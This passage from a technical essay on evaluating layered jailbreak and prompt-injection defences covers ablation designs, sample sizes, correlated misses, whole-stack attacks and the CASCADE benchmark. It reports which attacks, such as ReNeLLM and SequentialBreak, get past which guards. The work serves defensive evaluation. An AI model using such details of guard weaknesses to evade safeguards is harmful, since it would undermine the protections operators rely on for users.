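Some papers use "main effect" for a layer's effect when every other layer is off, which here would be 40 points for the filter instead of 25. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of 27 combinations of instructions (three kinds with three settings each), uses both meanings. It defines a main effect as an average, but its formula for the interaction adds up effects measured in isolation and works only with those. With two layers, subtracting the averaged effects from the starting rate always gives the measured result for both layers together (80 − 25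 − 35 = 20), so the interaction would always appear to be zero.

### Removing one layer at a time

Ablation studies take less work than other ways to test a stack. In a leave-one-out test, the experimenter removes each layer from the full stack in turn and measures how much worse the stack performs without it. This can hide the value of layers that overlap. If the shop's filter and guard model stop the same 90 of 100 attacks, removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lets all 90 through.

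Yang's data on agents' actions contain a real case. If requests for human review count as misses, the rule layer and the four judges together missed 2 of 560 dangerous actions. Removing all four judges would have raised the number of misses to 78, but removing any single judge would have raised it to at most 4, so a leave-one-out test would make every judge look nearly worthless.

The same thing happens inside neural networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For one digit, removing a particular pair of units made the network misclassify more than half of the examples it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone.

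Adding layers one at a time to an undefended system has a different weakness, because the credit each layer gets depends on the order. In the two-by-two example, the filter removes 40 points if added first and 10 if added second. *MAS-Guard* (2026), which tests guardrails for teams of AI agents, reports that protections on the individual agents lowered attack success from 27.1 to 7.8 per cent, and that adding checks on message topics lowered it further, to 5.1 per cent. The topic checks therefore removed 2.7 points when added to the agent protections, but they could remove a very different amount on their own.

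An operator can detect overlap between layers with fairly few tests by testing each layer alone and the full stack without it. With seven layers, that takes 16 set-ups, including the full stack and the undefended model. A layer that stops many attacks alone but makes no difference when removed must overlap with others, although these tests don't show which ones.

### What testing every combination costs

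Seven layers have 128 subsets and 21 pairs, and the full stack can run in 5,040 orders. Most researchers can't repeat a strong attack on every subset. Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search tried about 720 prompts for each of 100 goals and ran three times. Repeating it on all 128 subsets would take nearly 28 million prompts, even if each subset were tested in only one order.

Much of this work is unnecessary if the attacks are fixed. A claim about a particular stack concerns only one order, and layers that only block give the same final result in any order. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, only the priming prompt and the aggregator do anything other than block. With a fixed set of prompts, an experimenter could run the four on-off combinations of those two and record the verdicts of the other five layers each time. Those four rounds would cover all 128 subsets of the seven layers. This shortcut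 doesn't work against an adaptive attacker, because each stack then requires a new search for attacks.

Fractional factorial designs save work by testing only some of the combinations. Four layers have 16 subsets, and one standard design uses the eight that have an even number of layers on: none, all four, and each of the six pairs. These eight runs are enough to estimate all four main effects without mixing them with interactions between pairs.

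The drawback is confounding, which means losing the ability to estimate some effects separately, according to *Confounding (also called aliasing)* in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. If the four layers are A, B, C and D, then in all eight runs A and B have the same setting exactly when C and D do. If attack success is unexpectedly high in the runs where both pairs match, the experimenter can't tell whether A is interfering with B or C with D. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) uses a chemical experiment of this design to show that the six pairwise interactions yield only three estimates, each mixing two interactions.

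These designs also assume that interactions among three or more factors are small. ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls this the sparsity of effects principle and recommends the designs for early screening, when there are many factors to investigate. The assumption is doubtful for layered defences, because the overlaps between pairs of layers do not determine how many attacks get past all three.

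The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three independent layers each halve attack success, from 80 to 40, 20 and then 10 per cent. Measured in percentage points, they have a three-way interaction of 10 points, although none affects another. The interaction disappears if the experimenter analyses the logarithms of the success rates, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. But zero has no logarithm, and good stacks often reduce the measured success rate to zero.

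For seven layers, 16 runs can separate the main effects from the pairwise interactions. Separating the 21 pairwise interactions from each other takes 64 runs in a standard fractional design, half the full set of 128.

Whatever fraction an experimenter chooses, they should also test the stack they intend to use. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used the eight-run design to study four aids for AI coding agents. The combination that the main effects predicted to be best had three aids switched on, so it was not among the eight runs, and the researchers had to test it separately.

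If the aim is only to find combinations that break, even fewer runs are needed. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in a NIST guide to combinatorial testing, describe covering arrays, which software testers use when they cannot try every combination of settings. A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. Six set-ups are enough for seven layers. They would be too few to measure interactions, but they would expose a fault like the one that made Bhowmik's reranker crash inside the stack.

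### How many attacks are enough?

If n independent attacks all fail, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate all n attacks would fail only about 5 per cent of the time. To claim a rate below 0.1 per cent with that confidence, the shop needs about 3,000 attacks without a success.

| What the shop wants to show | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
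| Fewer than 1% get through, and none do in the test | 300 |
| Fewer than 0.1% get through, and none do in the test | 3,000 |
| Fewer than 0.1% get through, but one does in the test | 4,700 |
| The joint miss rate is 2%, not a predicted 1% | about 1,000 |
| One stack misses 2% and another 1%, tested on different attacks | about 2,300 for each |

The last two figures are for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The figure of 1,000 treats the predicted 1 per cent as exact. If the prediction comes from measured miss rates, it is uncertain, so the shop needs more attacks. Testing two stacks on the same attacks can reduce the number needed, to about 800 if every attack that beats the better stack also beats the worse one.

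An experimenter who tests many pairs also needs a stricter significance threshold for each. At the 5 per cent level, about one of 21 independent pairs would appear correlated by chance.

These numbers all hold only if trials are independent, and repeated attempts at the same goal are not. The results of Alotaibi and Ahmed's three searches against the undefended model, with 100 goals in each, had a correlation of 0.62. For estimating success on other goals of the same kind, those 300 attempts give about as much information as 134 independent ones. The interval around the 74 per cent success rate is then about 67 to 81 per cent, rather than the published 69 to 79.

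Dependence is even stronger when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports no leaks past its output filter in 15,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the leak rate would be below 0.02 per cent. But Deep and colleagues ran the filter alone in only three campaigns. Even if half of all such campaigns eventually produced a leak, there would be a one-in-eight chance of seeing none in three.

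The length of a campaign also matters. Deep and colleagues warn that tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can seriously overrate a defence. Their results suggest that even 100 rounds is too few, because two of the defences that eventually failed lasted more than 240.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has released optstop, a tool that helps evaluators decide when to stop testing. It keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise or stable enough. An operator who stopped at the first favourable result would tend to overrate the stack.

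A test supports claims only about the kinds of attack it included, however large the sample. For example, three thousand failed suffix attacks support a claim about suffix attacks made in the same way, but not about attacks that reword requests.

### When a test finds no correlation

A small test can miss a correlation that matters. Suppose two layers are tested on the same 100 attacks and each misses 10. If their misses are independent, an average of 1 attack would get past both. Finding 2 would be no evidence against independence, yet a true joint miss rate of 2 per cent would let through twice as many attacks as multiplying the two layers' miss rates would suggest.

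Even zero joint misses can be weak evidence. In one of Yang's collections, the rule layer shared no misses with any of the judges among 129 dangerous actions. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that each pair's joint miss rate is probably below 2.3 per cent.

An experimenter needs an equivalence test to show that two layers are close to independent. This kind of test starts by assuming that the layers are dependent. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses the largest dependence that would be too small to matter. The test succeeds only if the whole confidence interval for the dependence, usually at 90 per cent, lies within that limit.

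Yang's main limit is already quite generous, since it lets one layer's odds of a miss as much as double or halve when the other layer misses. For two layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks, doubling the odds raises the joint miss rate from 1 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. Yet for three of the four pairs that Yang tested, the interval around the estimate would have been too wide to fit within the limit even if the estimate had shown perfect independence.

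The experimenter also needs to check that the limit would exclude layers known to fail together. Yang set a second limit, a correlation below 0.30, and all four pairings of the rule layer with a judge passed it. But the pairing of GPT-5.5 with Sonnet also passed, although the odds of one missing an attack were 8.5 times as high when the other missed it. Yang had planned this check in advance and rejected the second limit because of the result.

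Independence is harder to demonstrate for better layers, because there are fewer misses to compare. Under Yang's main limit, a test of two truly independent layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would need about 2,200 attacks to give them an 80 per cent chance of passing. If each layer missed 1 per cent, the test would need about 180,000.

Most operators don't need to prove that their layers miss attacks independently. The shop wants to know how many attacks get past all its layers, and it can measure that number and estimate an upper limit without explaining why some attacks get past more than one layer. In Yang's data, for example, the upper limit of 2.6 per cent on attacks that get past both the rule layer and Opus holds whether or not their misses are independent. Independence matters mainly to someone who wants to estimate the miss rate of an untested stack by multiplying the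 miss rates of its layers.

### Attacking the whole stack

To learn what a determined attacker could achieve, the shop has to attack the assembled stack with knowledge of every layer. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) says evaluations should use both hand-written and automatically optimised attacks, and make a best effort to adapt existing attacks to the defence. It found that several published defences had been evaluated without this adaptation.

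The shop's testers may still have less time or skill than a real attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, suggests making up for this by giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the defences or loosened thresholds. If the stack survives with looser thresholds, the operator has some margin for error. But looser thresholds also change which attacks reach the later layers, so the shop should test the actual settings too.

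A failed attack on the stack is evidence only about that attacker and budget. The evidence is more convincing if the same attacker, with the same budget, succeeds against the undefended model and against each layer alone. Otherwise the attack may have failed because it was weak.

### Testing harmless requests and other models

Harmless requests are easier to test because customers are not trying to defeat the stack. A random sample of the shop's past messages is much like the messages it will receive next month. If the stack wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 such messages, the true rate of wrong refusals is probably between about 1 and 3 per cent.

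A factorial experiment also takes little work here, because it needs no new search for each set-up. Alotaibi and Ahmed already had three of the four refusal rates needed to test their explanation for the stack's extra refusals, and they could have got the fourth from one run with just the priming prompt and the aggregator.

Changing the chat model can reverse a guardrail stack's effect. In the simulated control room that Lee and colleagues built, the stack lowered attack success on GPT-5.4-mini by 16.7 points in one configuration and 11.1 in another, but raised it for some other models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails react to structured outputs, such as formal requests for an action. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote more of its harmful messages as ordinary prose, which the guardrails' classifier did not examine. Lee and colleagues did not establish that this caused the difference, but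 an operator who switches models has good reason to repeat the test.

New attacks can also reverse a comparison between stacks. Under the strict scoring, pairing the rule layer with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons on one of Yang's collections. On the collection that the rules had not been written for, the pairing with the rule layer was clearly better in only 1 of the 12, and 9 comparisons reversed.

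Luo and Han found that well-chosen combinations of defences gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. They tested only single-message attacks by an attacker who could not see inside the model. Their result is strong evidence about attacks of that type, but an operator worried about long conversations or planted documents would need further tests.

### What official guidance asks for

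AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. Developers should then list the safeguards, document evidence that these are sufficient, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they should decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. AISI recommends that outsiders either gather the evidence or assess it.

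The guidance accepts red-teaming (testing by playing the attacker) of either the combined safeguards or individual ones. Under that wording, a developer could present evidence about each safeguard separately and never attack the stack. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025) says that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and describes a way to test some parts separately and combine the results.

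Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI, give a worked example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their example, a hypothetical developer protects a chatbot with refusal training, input and output classifiers, and account bans, among other safeguards. Testers attack all of these together except the bans, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. When a tester would have been banned, the developer lets them continue but adds a time penalty. A separate team estimates the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks that make it hard to open a new account.

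This method is much sounder than multiplying separate miss rates, because it tests the safeguards that handle messages together, including any interactions between them, and counts how often attackers would have lost their accounts. It produces a curve of how many harmful requests testers fulfil as they spend more time, which is more informative than a success rate after one fixed amount of time. The method assumes that a ban only delays attackers, and by about the same amount each time. Attackers who obtain many accounts in advance might be delayed less than this. Clymer and colleagues require the developer to argue that each separate evaluation errs on the side of caution.

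*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, goes further. It asks developers to report false refusals as well as how well the safeguards protect against misuse, and to assess each major deployment separately, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It says that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

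The Frontier Model Forum, AI companies' own industry body, makes no claim in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) about which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. In another report, the Forum says that some developers have begun to estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, taking account of how well the safeguards work together.

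Even a thorough evaluation of a whole stack goes out of date. In February 2026, a year after publishing its principles, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks work on almost any forbidden request. A developer whose evidence predated the announcement would have had to test its stack again.

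## How can a benchmark be designed to test combinations?

Luo and Han built CASCADE to find out which safeguards a chatbot's operator should combine. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and ended with three recommended stacks. Testing every combination was impractical, so they narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They sorted the attacks into five groups and ran them on six chat models with no added defence. Attacks in the same group got the same number of queries per harmful goal, between 5 and 80 depending on the group. Five effective attacks went forward.
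2. They sorted the defences by position: guards on the incoming message, modifications that add text to the message, and guards on the reply. They ran ordinary instructions through each defence and through combinations from the same position, and kept those that did least harm to the quality of the answers.
3. They ran the five attacks against the remaining defences and combinations, using 100 harmful goals and two older chat models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.
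4. They took the best sets from each position, joined them into longer stacks and attacked those.

A goal counts as reached if at least one query within the budget succeeds. An attack with several versions has to split the budget among them, so it can't score better just because it had more tries. As a control, Luo and Han gave plain requests the same budgets. Attacks that ask the model to play an unrestricted character reached at most 1 per cent of goals on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests reached 7 and 5 per cent, so Luo and Han dropped that whole group of attacks.

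After this screening, the study tested only 5 of the attacks and 11 of the defences against each other. The whole study still took about 2,200 hours of GPU time.

### Single guards and combinations

For each set of defences, Luo and Han calculated the percentage reduction in goals reached, then averaged it over the five attacks and two models. They measured answer quality by how often a judge preferred the defended model's answers to a reference model's.

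| Position | Defences | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Likelihood filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Incoming message | PromptGuard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Incoming message | GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| Incoming message | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Incoming message | PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Incoming message | PromptGuard 2, WildGuard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 94.2% | −9.9% |
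| Added text | Reminder to behave responsibly | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Reply | Llama Guard 3 | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| Reply | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Reply | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Reply | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | −8.9% |

No single guard reached 80 per cent, but combinations of guards from the same position did, often with little extra loss of answer quality. Adding PromptGuard 2 to WildGuard, for example, caused no further loss.

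The three recommended stacks suit operators with different priorities:

| Priority | Stack | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Parameters in added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | PromptGuard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, then the reminder, then Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | PromptGuard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, then Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
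| Low memory | PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard, both on the incoming message | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

### What the averages hide

The low-memory stack and the set of three guards on the reply both average 86.7 per cent, but they fail against different attacks. SequentialBreak hides the harmful request in a series of other tasks, and ReNeLLM uses a language model to rewrite it. The table shows how many of 100 goals each attack reached.

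| Defences | SequentialBreak (Vicuna, GPT-3.5) | ReNeLLM (Vicuna, GPT-3.5) | Most goals reached by any other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 and WildGuard on the message | 9, 10 | 43, 57 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on the reply | 53, 51 | 4, 2 | 7 |
| Both sets, with the reminder between them | 6, 7 | 2, 3 | 0 |

An operator who saw only the two averages would have no reason to combine these sets. Together with the reminder, they gave a 98.2 per cent reduction, the largest of any stack in the study. Luo and Han did not recommend that stack, which lowered answer quality by 14.3 per cent.

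An average of percentages can also make two very different stacks look alike. In a later test on GPT-5.4-mini with 200 goals, the answer-quality stack scored 92.3 per cent and the low-memory stack 90.4 per cent. Across the five attacks, 3 goals got through the answer-quality stack and 44 got through the low-memory one. The scores are close because one attack had reached only 4 goals with no defence, so when one of those 4 got past the answer-quality stack, it took 5 points off that stack's average.

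The order of the layers also mattered. Luo and Han combined the reminder with another modification, which adds ten examples of refusals to the prompt. Applying the examples before the reminder reduced attack success by 30.5 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for the reverse order. It also lowered answer quality more, by 13.9 per cent compared with 9.7 per cent. About two-thirds of the difference in protection comes from one attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded on 22 goals with the examples first and 78 with the reminder first. On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded on nearly every goal in both orders. A benchmark should therefore keep the order fixed, but these results don't show that putting the examples first is better in general.

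The published results also show how much the reminder helped when it was combined with different defences. Testing five attacks on 100 goals and two models gives 1,000 chances to reach a goal.

| Other defences in the stack | Goals reached without the reminder | Goals reached with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 959 | 789 |
| PromptGuard 2 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the message | 168 | 136 |
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on the reply | 160 | 160 |
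| All four | 53 | 32 |

The reminder made no difference when added to the two guards on the reply, perhaps because they already caught the replies it would have prevented. It seems to have helped when added to all four guards, but 9 of the 53 goals in the last row look like an error. All nine come from two attacks that PromptGuard 2 blocked every time when it was tested alone. Adding guards that only block can't let more attacks through, so something else must have differed between the runs. Without the nine goals, the remaining improvement from 44 to 32 could be due to chance. The error changes the stack's average by less than a point, and nobody could have found it from the averages alone.

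### What the four steps left out

Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks that are good at beating a particular defence. They argue that picking attacks known to beat certain defences would bias the comparison against those defences, and that testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources.

Choosing attacks by their strength against undefended models can leave out those that would expose a defence's weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search was stronger than their rewriting model against undefended Vicuna, but the rewriting model exposed the guard's weakness. A benchmark that chose attacks in this way would have kept only the genetic search. CASCADE dropped TAP, which was the best attack in its group on Claude Sonnet 4 but not on average. TAP refines its prompts over repeated attempts,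 much as the rewriting model did. A quick remedy would be to run every attack briefly against one defence from each position before discarding any.

The other limit comes from choosing the best sets in each position before combining positions. This finds the best overall stack only if the positions don't affect each other. Luo and Han point out that a modified message can change how a guard on the reply behaves, and that two mediocre sets might make a better stack than two good ones. The procedure can also miss a guard that works well against only one kind of attack. The likelihood filter was the best single guard against one attack with optimised suffixes, cutting the goals reached from 93 and 94 to 1 and 2. But it did little against the other attacks, so its average was poor and it never appeared in a stack with guards on the reply.

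Attacks also had equal budgets only within their own group. ReNeLLM had 80 queries per goal, while an attack that tells the model not to refuse had 5, so the study can't show which of the two is more dangerous.

### How much of the refusing does the guard do?

A benchmark for stacked defences also has to identify which layer stopped each failed attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated a guard's refusals from those of the chat model behind it. They needed no extra experiments, because a guard that blocks a message returns a fixed sentence in place of the model's reply. Anyone who runs the guard can count those sentences exactly and attribute the other refusals to the model.

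They tested WildGuard, which reads only text, in front of two open models that accept both text and images. They varied the text that reached the guard and kept the guard, the models, the set of harmful requests and the judge the same.

| What the guard received | Blocked by the guard, out of 100 | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request written in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
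| The request as the attacker sent it, disguised as code or formal logic | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the first two situations. The last can arise only in a test, because a real guard never sees the request as it was before the attacker disguised it. In that situation attacks succeeded 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 48 per cent when the guard read what the attacker had sent.

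This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues examined released test software and a widely used benchmark, and found that records often store the original request beside the disguised one without marking which one a defence should read. They found no published result that this had inflated. In their own experiments, though, another defence appeared to lower attack success on one model by 63 points when it could read the original requests, and by a statistically insignificant 3 points when it could not.

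Zhang and colleagues make clear that a guard's share of refusals does not measure the protection it gives. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 undisguised requests in front of either model. With InternVL3, those blocks made up 84 per cent of all refusals, but attack success was 5 per cent with or without the guard because the model would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway. With Pixtral, the same number of blocks reduced attack success from 45 to 9 per cent.

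The same thing happens between layers, because whichever layer comes first gets the credit for attacks that a later one would have stopped. Rao and colleagues sent 1,456 attacks through a stack that compares each prompt with known attacks and then runs two classifiers on it. The stack let 719 through, but the chat model complied with only 15 of them. Adding a simple text classifier blocked another 668 attacks, yet reduced the number that succeeded by only 15, to zero.

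To score a layer, a benchmark must therefore measure what the layer blocked and what would have happened to the same attacks without it. Block counts still help show why a layer fails. WildGuard, for example, blocked none of the harmful images and none of the harmless ones because it never receives images.

### Choices for a benchmark of combinations

A benchmark can make defences interchangeable within one system, so that a difference between two results can't come from a different chat model or judge. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) does this for agents that act in a physical environment, and reports both how often the guard fails to intervene and how often the harm occurs. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) provides interchangeable attacks, defences and judges for chatbots. Most of the software needed to test combinations therefore already exists.

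A benchmark for stacked defences would need to store the original request separately from the input each layer received, especially where an earlier layer rewrites the message. The judge needs the original request to decide whether an attack succeeded, but each defence should be given only what reached it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, a format that stores the original test item separately from the input the model received. It already holds more than 10 million responses from 444 models.

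**A benchmark should use a shared, fixed set of attacks and report results for each one.** Researchers can combine results from separate studies only if the studies used the same attacks. Maiorano fixed a list of 17 attacks and the expected outcome of each before the first run, and published the list in a form that would reveal any later change. Developers can train their defences on published attacks, so the benchmark should leave some unpublished.

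**An arm with no added defence.** Without it, a layer gets credit for the chat model's own refusals.

A benchmark can invite people to attack the whole stack, since a fixed list of attacks can't show what a determined attacker would achieve. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The 40 set-ups in the main phase covered four defences singly and all four together, and participants knew how each defence worked. Each record identifies the defences, the model, the team and the steps that succeeded, so researchers can distinguish an attack that a detector caught from one that evaded detection but failed to make the assistant act. Attacks that the detectors missed were much less likely to make the assistant act than those they caught, so evading detection seems to make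 an attack less effective. Stacking the defences significantly reduced the attacks' success.

A benchmark can send harmless prompts through the whole stack to measure how often it wrongly blocks them. Rao and colleagues measured false refusals only for individual defences. Their text classifier wrongly blocked 13.0 per cent of harmless prompts and their pair of classifiers 5.5 per cent. In a stack containing both, these two defences must together wrongly block between 13.0 and 18.5 per cent, and the third layer could block more. Running the harmless prompts through the stack would have given the exact figure.

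A benchmark should give the attacker the same number of tries against every stack, because two stacks are comparable only if those numbers match. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many published comparisons of attack success do not compare like with like, for reasons of this kind. The count should include tries that a guard blocks as well as those that reach the model.

**Recorded versions and dates.** When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 of their measurements on different days with the same settings, attack success varied by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. An experimenter who tests a stack in May and its layers in August could mistake such a change for an interaction between layers. Running all the set-ups within the same few days reduces this risk.

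### What a paper on one defence can add

Few researchers have the resources to build a benchmark like this, but anyone who tests a single defence can make the result useful to others. The easiest step is to release the outcome for each attack, which the experiment has already produced. If two papers use the same fixed attacks and their defences only block attacks, a reader can match the records to count the attacks that both defences miss, with no new experiments.

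Each published record needs an identifier for the attack, the exact text the defence received, the defence's verdict, and whether the undefended model complied. If the defence produces a score, releasing that too lets others apply a different threshold. Researchers can publish these records without releasing dangerous material. Zhang and colleagues released the verdict on every prompt in 229 sets of results but withheld the harmful replies, and anyone can recalculate their figures from those files without running a model.

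The next step is to test the defence alongside one widely used layer. This requires four set-ups: no defence, the new defence alone, the common layer alone, and both together. A single-defence study already covers the first two. If both defences only block incoming messages and the attacks are fixed, running the common layer once over the saved prompts is enough to cover the other two.

CASCADE provides an example, with PromptGuard 2 as the common layer. Adding the likelihood filter increased the average reduction in attack success by 15.6 points, most of the 19.2 it achieved alone. Adding WildGuard increased it by 32.7 points, less than half of the 79.9 it achieved alone. WildGuard was still the better addition, but its lead over the filter fell from about 61 points to 17.

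The common layer should be free to download, so that others can run the same version, and it should miss enough attacks that the new defence has some left to stop. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 are reasonable candidates because several groups already use them. The result applies to one common layer and one set of attacks, so it doesn't replace testing the pair against an attack designed to beat it.

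### Do the results go out of date too quickly?

A benchmark's results may apply only to the stack it tested, at the time it was tested. Models change constantly, and an operator's stack will rarely match the one in the benchmark. Google withdrew one of the models during Zhang and colleagues' study, so some of the comparisons can never be completed. Luo and Han did most of their testing on models that were already old, partly because the attacks almost never succeeded against the best commercial ones.

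There is some evidence that results carry over. Luo and Han tested their three stacks again on two newer models, with a mostly different set of harmful goals:

| Stack | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Answer quality | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Low memory | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The low-memory stack was weak here too, and ReNeLLM succeeded on 57 per cent of goals against it on Gemini. The test used the same five attacks as before, so it shows that the results hold for new models and goals, but not whether they hold for new attacks. The low-memory stack wrongly refused 1.2 per cent of 250 harmless prompts on both models, while the other two stacks refused between 7.2 and 8.0 per cent.

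Attacks lose effectiveness against newer models at different rates. Abdelnabi and colleagues collected attacks against GPT-4o-mini and a small Microsoft model, and 47 per cent of them later succeeded against GPT-5 mini. They also generated 500 new attacks using the successful ones as a guide, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini but only 10 against GPT-5.2.

The objection is right about the headline figures, which nobody should apply to a new system without testing it, but it is weaker against the records behind them. A guard's verdict on an incoming message depends only on the text it reads, which is why Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 requests in front of each of Zhang and colleagues' two models. That verdict stays valid until someone changes the guard. The chat model's replies go out of date when an operator replaces the model. If a benchmark stores verdicts and replies separately, the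 operator can reuse the input guards' verdicts on the fixed attacks and rerun only the messages that got past them.
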